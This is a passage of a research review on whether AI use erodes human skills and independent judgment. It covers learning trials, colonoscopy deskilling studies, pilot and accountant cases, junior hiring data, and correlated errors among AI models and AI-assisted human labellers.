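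In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. AI users could pass this filter by copying answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment with 585 people, they instead filtered participants with a test taken before the AI became available. The gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. AI users also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

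In the second experiment, AI users who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 37 people who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. They did better than the control group despite working in almost the same conditions, so their lead must come largely from differences between the people in the two groups. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. All these groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but it had only three easy questions.

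### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use AI however they liked, and about 70% of them used it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students with access to AI scored about 7 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56%.

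That result may be too high because some students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. A test a week later is more trustworthy because nobody broke the rules. The AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 standard deviations) higher, although a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect.

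Students who had the AI write for them submitted essays that scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the control group's. Their advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI, though only about half a dozen students had used the AI this way. Students in the control group guessed that AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

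The largest 2026 trial, Google's *Teaching with Gemini*, enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Google chose classrooms at random and asked their teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of the weekly lessons for eight weeks. Those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on an unaided test. Google has a commercial interest in this result, but it registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The teachers planned and supervised the lessons, so the gain may not carry over to students using the feature alone at home.

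Some adults have also kept part of what they gained with AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had to explain the cause of a workplace problem after losing access to an AI assistant. Less educated participants kept some of their improvement, though they were tested immediately after the task. Contractor and Reyes also cite research by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. If that pattern is common, AI could improve the skills of existing experts without helping novices become experts.

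### Comparing the effects

The table shows the effects on unaided tests. The last column gives the percentage of people without AI whom the average AI user would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Trial | Unaided test | Effect (standard deviations) | Outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a code library | −0.74 | 23% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | −0.20 | 42% |
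| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Mathematics exam | −0.19 | 42% |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Mathematics exam | −0.01 | 50% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Facts and concepts, a week later | +0.21 | 58% |
| Google | Mathematics after eight weeks | +0.26 | 60% |

Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 trials by other researchers that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The biggest gains came from small trials, including one of 0.86 in a study of 95 students, while effects in the four trials with more than 500 students ranged from −0.19 to 0.26. This pattern is a common sign that small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of AI in mathematics learning,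 reports a larger average of 0.52 across 37 studies, but the effects vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool.

Differences in rewards may explain part of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin paid the engineers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues also paid participants the same whether or not their answers were right. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct test answer. Copying an answer is more attractive when learning brings no reward. Many junior jobs resemble Shen and Tamkin's experiment more closely, because the work is due right away and the benefit of learning comes years later.

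### Why attempting the problem first can help

A student who tries a problem before asking for help has a line of reasoning that the AI can correct. If she sees the solution first, she may follow every step and still be unable to produce it herself. The solution also removes her reason to try. Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model in which AI makes studying more productive by answering questions. In the same model, a student's own work doesn't improve her essay if she can hand in one written by AI, so she puts in less effort and learns less.

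Six experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes provide better evidence than the comparisons by style of use, because researchers randomly varied how they steered people using the same AI. In four of them, steering people towards doing more of the thinking raised unaided scores, by 0.18 standard deviations with Bastani and colleagues' hints, 0.13 to 0.14 with required note-taking, 0.22 with written guidance and 0.78 with a structured series of prompts. It did not help in the other two. In one of these, students learning Esperanto who received written advice on using ChatGPT pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam.

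These figures are from comparisons of guided and open assistance, so they do not show that guided AI is better than no AI. The hints in Bastani and colleagues' study only brought students back to the control group's level.

Making people wait for AI help does not always improve learning. In a Berlin trial with 334 university students, an AI tutor that explained economics texts raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations when it was available throughout. When students had to read alone for ten minutes first, the gain was only 0.13 and could have been due to chance. Reading a text is different from attempting a problem, and a tutor that explains a passage still leaves the student work to do. The benefit of attempting a task alone first probably depends on whether the AI would otherwise do the part that teaches the skill.

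### The dispute over brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as showing that AI harms the brain. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote short essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest statistical links between signals from different parts of the scalp (connectivity). People in this group were also worse at quoting from their essays.

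Only 18 of the 54 took part in a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had used no tools switched to ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose but stayed below that of people who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible lasting harm "cognitive debt". With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, and the participants were also writing about topics they had already covered.

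Weaker connectivity does not necessarily mean harm. Kosmyna told Nature (in an article reprinted by Scientific American) that more brain activity can indicate deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that the study counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which does not measure a group's overall brain activity. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is a strict standard.

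They also object that the study involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, with no clear explanation of how the results were corrected for that number. If AI had no effect, about 50 of 1,000 uncorrected tests would appear significant at the usual 5% level. People also naturally remember their own sentences better than a chatbot's, which makes the quoting result less surprising. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence of lost skill than a lower score on an unaided exam would be.

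### Effects over months and years

In the trials described here, the longest gap between using AI and taking an unaided test was a week. A five-month Python course in Taipei lasted longer, but all its students had an AI tutor, so the trial does not show whether the tutor itself helped. It randomly varied whether students got problems matched to their progress or in a fixed order, and matching raised scores on the unaided final exam by 0.15 standard deviations. The tutor's inventor described the gain as worth six to nine months of schooling but told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

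Longer-term evidence comes from studies without random assignment. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After adopting AI, students scored higher on homework but lower in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance exams. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users did as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework.

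*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years of work on a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI can easily answer with problems that it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that study time fell sharply on the problems AI can easily answer, and that students later did worse on supervised retention tests. Other changes, such as students' habits after the pandemic, are less likely to explain these results because they should have affected both kinds of problem.

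These losses are compatible with the gain Contractor and Reyes found, because their students had little opportunity to study less. Both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes. If AI raises what a student learns per hour by 10% but she studies 30% less, she learns 23% less overall. The models of shared knowledge depend on how much people change their effort in response to AI, which a laboratory session of fixed length cannot measure. To estimate this effort elasticity, a trial would have to let students choose how long to study and randomly vary the AI's accuracy.

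### Beginners and the skills they still need

Most participants in these trials were students or people new to the task, so the results mainly concern failure to acquire skill. Evidence on whether experienced people lose skills they already have comes from workplace records, such as those in the Polish colonoscopy study described in Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*. AI usage records do not settle either question. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that they show people applying existing expertise but not whether anyone is forming the new expertise a profession needs to renew itself. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

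The tools have also changed. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o in a chat window, where people had to write a question and read the reply. They expect a larger loss from coding agents, which require even less participation.

A low score matters only if people still need the skill. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz partly because AI makes remembering the exact commands less important. They tested finding errors because people need that skill to check the AI's work, but it too will matter less if AI becomes reliable at finding its own errors. Fractions are harder to judge. Few adults need to multiply them by hand, but children who struggle with fractions tend to struggle with later mathematics, so a skill that adults rarely use may still be necessary for learning other skills.

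## Records of experts at work and of junior hiring

To find out whether experienced people lose a skill after they start using AI, researchers need records of how well they worked without it, both before and after that point. Some of the best records come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

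### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

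Working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

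The study did not randomise the comparison between the months before and after AI was introduced, although the date determined which patients got AI. It also had no control group of similar clinics that never introduced AI. Other changes that winter could therefore have caused the fall.

Age alone can't explain much of the six-point drop in the adenoma detection rate. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points to lower the overall rate by six, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. The later group also had more men, which should have raised the rate. An unrecorded difference between the groups is harder to rule out, because the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients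 had come.

The workload also rose, from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking at the bowel wall, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

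The procedures with AI give a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than the same doctors had without AI a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busy doctors may have missed more of them with or without AI. The drop could also reflect a real decline in the doctors' attention that the AI only partly offset.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have fallen only to 26.4%. The women may have lost more skill because they had more to begin with, or their autumn rate may have been unusually high.

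Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also being used to detect growths. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less thoroughly without it, but could go back to searching properly within weeks, in which case the stock of skill, in the fisheries model's terms, would still be there.

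In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does and may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This is possible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test it.

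### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The closest to such a test so far is a Norwegian trial without random assignment. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

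| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Three of the six found more growths at the end than at the start, and three found fewer. The other doctors did better with AI and seem to have kept part of the gain, but the part they kept almost disappears after adjusting for differences between doctors, because some doctors with low detection rates did few procedures in the last phase.

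In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Among Norway's experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth fell by 7% (95% confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). Although the two studies counted different growths, the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, while a smaller loss is still possible.

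Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any bad habit the Norwegian doctors had formed might have faded during the last phase. But a Japanese hospital kept AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no decline in the rooms without it (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. They might have improved more without AI, since three years is long enough to learn from experience, but the study does not support the idea that mixing aided and unaided work causes the loss.

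*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. There is even less evidence about doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later procedures, but they studied only six doctors.

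Many clinicians are still worried. Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These percentages don't show how many have lost skills, because a doctor can't count the adenomas she has missed. She may fear a loss that hasn't happened or fail to notice one that has.

### Accountants and pilots

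Some accountants in Finland did fail to notice. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that used a specialised non-AI program for over a decade to calculate depreciation on its fixed assets. These calculations are complicated in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system that left most of this work to its staff.

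The accountants couldn't say which features the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one had done. Long after the change, they found that the balance sheet no longer matched, and that nobody had made one of the required adjustments for two years.

The evidence is weaker than Lenharo's article suggests when it describes this as a group of accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and nobody tested their skills. One accountant had known the manual method and lost it. Another had started this work after the company automated it and had never learned the method, so she had not forgotten it. The third was their manager.

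They recovered by studying the rules, copying the old program's forms into a spreadsheet and paying the program's maker for advice. A company can do this because outsiders still have the knowledge, but if a whole profession forgot how to do a task, it would have nobody to hire.

Research on pilots measures skill directly. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, had 57 airline pilots fly an approach to Munich in a simulator and disabled the autopilot on the way down. The airline scheduled nearly all of them at random, so the sample was not skewed toward confident volunteers. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains strayed further from the ideal path than their licence allows, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours as the first officers but averaged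 only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6.

The captains were also twenty years older and flew a heavier aircraft. A larger study, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), separated some of these factors by testing 126 captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. The best predictor of performance was whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because they use automation so much and partly because they make few flights, so the study shows the effect of too little practice but doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

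Some skills survive a lack of practice better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found that 16 Boeing 747 pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well, even though they rarely practised without the automatic aids. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Supervising a machine depends more on skills like these last two, so people who oversee AI could lose the skills they need for the job while still being able to carry out its routine steps.

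### What customer-support workers kept

By contrast, the best-known workplace study of generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), examined 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. According to Tsipursky, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with it, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

The assistant sometimes broke down, so the researchers could see how agents worked without it. Caosun and Aral recommend this kind of natural test for detecting skill loss. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during these outages, and less experienced agents had started to communicate more like the best ones.

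An agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use the same wording with the next customer. The marker in a colonoscopy shows a doctor where to look but teaches her little about how to search. This difference could explain why novices gain from the suggested replies while experts gain nothing lasting from the marker, but no study has compared the two tools directly. The outages were also unplanned and limited to one company, so they do not show how much the agents would have remembered after months without the assistant.

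Customer support also has few skills that take a decade to learn, so agents' improvement within weeks doesn't show that professions such as surgery will be able to replace their retiring experts. That depends on whether employers still take on beginners.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Payroll records give the clearest sign that employers are hiring fewer junior workers. Catrinescu summarises research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) on US workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

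The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and in jobs that rely on knowledge people can learn from books. Both patterns fit with AI replacing beginners' work, and a general economic slowdown would not obviously produce them. However, AI was not adopted at random across occupations, so the affected jobs may also differ in other ways. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and when a hiring boom ends, employers usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Young workers in exposed jobs would then suffer first even without AI. Catrinescu also cites payroll data in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 peaked in late 2022 and was about 20% lower by September 2025. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so something else probably started that decline, though AI could have prolonged it.

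Official bodies are more cautious than the payroll researchers. The European Central Bank reports that the number of young people working in information and communication technology in the euro area fell by 18.6% in three years, but says there is not yet enough evidence to blame AI. It attributes the weakness in youth employment mainly to the economic cycle. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, says the role of language models "appears to be limited". Both studied much broader groups than the payroll study did, and an effect on a few occupations would be hard to see in such broad groups.

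Job advertisements have shifted towards experienced people. On the recruitment site Indeed, US postings for entry-level jobs in May 2026 were 7.5% lower than a year earlier, while postings for senior jobs were 14.7% higher. People with more than ten years of experience made 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs. If employers choose them, fewer beginners will be trained than the number of entry-level postings suggests. But postings do not measure hiring, and some employers plan to hire more beginners. IBM announced that it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to make sure it has senior staff later. US employers surveyed that spring planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before.

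### Why a shortage of experts would come late

A cut in junior hiring has no immediate effect on the number of experts. In a hypothetical profession, employers hire 1,000 beginners a year. Each beginner trains for ten years, works as an expert for thirty and then retires. The profession therefore has 10,000 trainees and 30,000 experts. Employers then cut hiring by 20%, to 800 a year.

| Years after the cut | Trainees | Experts | Experts if hiring recovers after ten years |
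|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 30 | 8,000 | 26,000 | 28,000 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 28,000 |
| 50 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |

For ten years the number of experts stays the same, because the people qualifying started before the cut. It then falls by 200 a year. If employers wait for that fall before they hire more beginners, ten small cohorts will already be in training, so the number of experts will keep falling for another ten years. It returns to normal only in year 50, after the last of those cohorts has retired.

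By this logic, a steady number of radiologists or senior engineers in 2026 is no evidence that AI is harmless to the supply of experts. The payroll data cover less than four years, so any effect on the number of experts would still be almost entirely in the future.

The example leaves out that employers in many professions could promote a larger share of their beginners. If only a quarter normally become senior, employers could make up for a 20% cut in beginners by promoting 31% of the smaller group. Some of those promoted would previously have been passed over, so average skill might fall, but the number of senior staff would not. A smaller supply of experts also causes no shortage if AI lets each expert do more, or if people need fewer experts.

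Junior hiring could also recover without renewing the supply of experts. In Catrinescu's model, junior employment is typically lowest around 2027. Juniors with AI then take over work that once required a senior person, and by 2035 they make up a larger share of staff than before. Yet fewer of them become senior, because they have less work to practise on. In Ide's model, which experts the juniors work beside also matters.

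### If the AI is better than the expert

Losing a skill may do no harm if a machine does the task better. Few people regret that accountants no longer add up long columns by hand. The same could become true of diagnosis. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 hard-to-diagnose patients a year. Its AI diagnoses 80% of them correctly, and its doctors, working alone, would diagnose 50% correctly.

With a gap that large, keeping doctors in practice so they can take over when the AI fails has a small direct benefit. The AI diagnoses 300 more patients correctly than the doctors would. If it were unavailable for 1% of patients, and the doctors had lost half their ability, two or three more patients a year would get a wrong diagnosis. A month without AI would add about twenty wrong diagnoses. Keeping doctors in practice matters more if a failure could affect every hospital at once, or if nobody could quickly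 restore the system.

Checking the AI's answers is worth more, but only if the doctor can tell when it is wrong. If she replaced its answer with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall back to 50%. If she corrected 50 of its 200 errors and left its right answers alone, accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%. A hospital should therefore worry more about whether she can recognise the AI's mistakes than about whether she can still diagnose every case alone.

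Colonoscopy is a harder case for the objection, because the AI assists a doctor rather than replacing one. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's rate rises from 28% to 36% with AI but falls to 22% when the AI is off. The clinic then finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than 43% of procedures. But the 36% may be too optimistic. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit if doctors searched less carefully on the days without it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, adds that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown that the tool prevents cancer.

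The AI can also mark only what the camera shows. A doctor still has to steer the camera, clean the bowel wall, look behind its folds and remove what she finds. Similarly, a written case for diagnosis already contains the patient's symptoms and test results, but in a clinic somebody has to notice that a patient is leaving something out or check whether an abdomen is tender. Accounting firms also have a legal reason to keep people who understand the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare, even if software did the calculation.

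AI developers also need experts, because testing a diagnostic AI requires cases with known answers, and many of those answers come from specialists who examined the patient or looked at tissue under a microscope. Follow-up and laboratory tests can confirm some diagnoses without much expert judgment, but when a new disease appears, somebody first has to recognise that the patients have something in common. If training takes ten years, the specialists who will do this work in 2040 have to start training by 2030.

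## Evidence on independent judgment

A doctor who checks an AI's diagnoses will catch few of its errors if she makes the same ones, however skilled she is. Independence is therefore valuable apart from skill. It also matters when many people's judgments are combined, such as when a developer asks people to rate a model's answers and trains the next model on their ratings.

Suppose $n$ people estimate a quantity equally well, and $c$ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If each error has variance $s^2$, the error of their average has variance $s^2[1+(n-1)c]/n$. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

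$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent estimates. With no correlation, 100 people count as 100 independent opinions. They count as about 9 if the correlation is 0.1 and about 3 if it is 0.3. Adding people soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed $1/c$.

People who consult the same AI can become more accurate individually but less accurate as a group. Suppose 100 people guess the weight of a crate, each with a typical error of 10 kg. If their errors are independent, the average of their guesses is typically 1 kg off. If everyone then moves their guess a quarter of the way towards the estimate of an AI that is as accurate as one person, each person's typical error falls to 7.9 kg, but the correlation between their errors rises to 0.1 and the average is typically 2.6 kg off. The average would get worse unless the AI's own typical error were below about 2.6 kg.

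Asking the AI helps each person but harms whoever relies on the average of their guesses. This harm is easier to prevent than overfishing, because people can write down their own guesses before they ask the AI, then include its guess in the average as one more.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar trade-off in fiction. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and 600 others to rate them. Some writers could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others up to five. Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written without GPT-4, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely raters thought a publisher would be to develop the story. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and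 close to zero for the most creative.

Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. On a computed similarity scale from 0 to 100, it raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.7 to 0.9 points. This effect was small, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that when everyone who adopts AI uses the same agent, their work improves and takes less effort, but the variety of work across the group declines as adoption spreads. Using more varied agents helped preserve it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that incentives can spread sameness even where people know it harms the group. It also notes that computed similarity scores may miss differences that a human reader would notice.

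AI can also increase the variety of people's ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas became more varied after they worked with an AI that asked them questions. An AI that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas in one creativity task, but not when they were inventing products.

### How advice changes people's judgments

Experiments on judgments are more direct evidence about independence than experiments on stories, because a story can't be wrong. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials in which an AI disagreed with them. The AI systems amplified biases in human judgments, and people who interacted with them became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people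 interacted with each other.

Changing one's answer to match an AI's is sensible if the AI is usually right, but people may also follow it when it is wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people matched faces much less accurately when the AI's prediction was wrong. But participants faced no consequences for mistakes, so they may have checked less carefully than a border officer would.

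Some people repeat an AI's errors after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI. In the third, a general warning that the AI could be wrong made people less likely to reproduce its bias when they later worked alone. The warning did not stop them from following wrong advice while they were using the AI.

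People also let AI express their opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI's version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about a third of all cases, they preferred it because they thought it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

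*Reactive Writers* (2026), based on 1,291 writing sessions and 19 interviews, found that people often read an AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then developed the AI's ideas. They did not notice this influence and felt fully in control, so asking people whether AI has affected their views is a poor way to find out.

### Different models, same mistakes

AI models' mistakes overlap considerably, which limits how much using a variety of models can protect independent judgment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would produce 33% agreement, but that baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more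 tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models it compared got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Kim and colleagues show that shared errors also distort evaluation. A model that grades other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

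In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number of opinions to nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was right for 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right for about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

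Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on tasks of this kind. This comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so if the models all read a sentence differently from most people, that counted as a shared error. But the nine models counted as only 2.0 judges on a separate test with fixed right answers, so the answer key does not explain all of the overlap. All nine are older than the leading models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes but may share more of the mistakes they still make.

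### Human labels produced with AI

Developers and researchers often pay people because they want judgments that do not come from a model, but they do not always get them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to summarise texts.

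Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which was 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk but only 8% on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged in the main surveys chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. On a question about drones, the flagged answers were also more similar in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the rest.

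Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and Mechanical Turk had problems with careless answers long before chatbots. About 41% of the survey's Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

Researchers sometimes keep crowdsourced answers that they suspect were written with AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers. Forty-four had noticed AI use, and six of those 44 had kept the affected answers without treating them differently. Of all 100 researchers, 38 had collected such data to train machine-learning models and 58 to evaluate models' output.

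*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how AI-influenced labels can make a model look better than it is. In its experiment, 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people labelling each excerpt. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked unaided, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, because the suggestions had moved their labels closer to its own. The suggestions also changed the findings about the community. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest personal motive for vaccination, with 4 excerpts, to one of the most common, with 19.

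It is less clear how much such labels harm training. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested reward models, which learn from human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of the training pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a quality check could easily miss. But the swaps were random, so many of their effects would cancel out. If workers all copy the same AI, they repeat the same errors, and the reward model can learn them.

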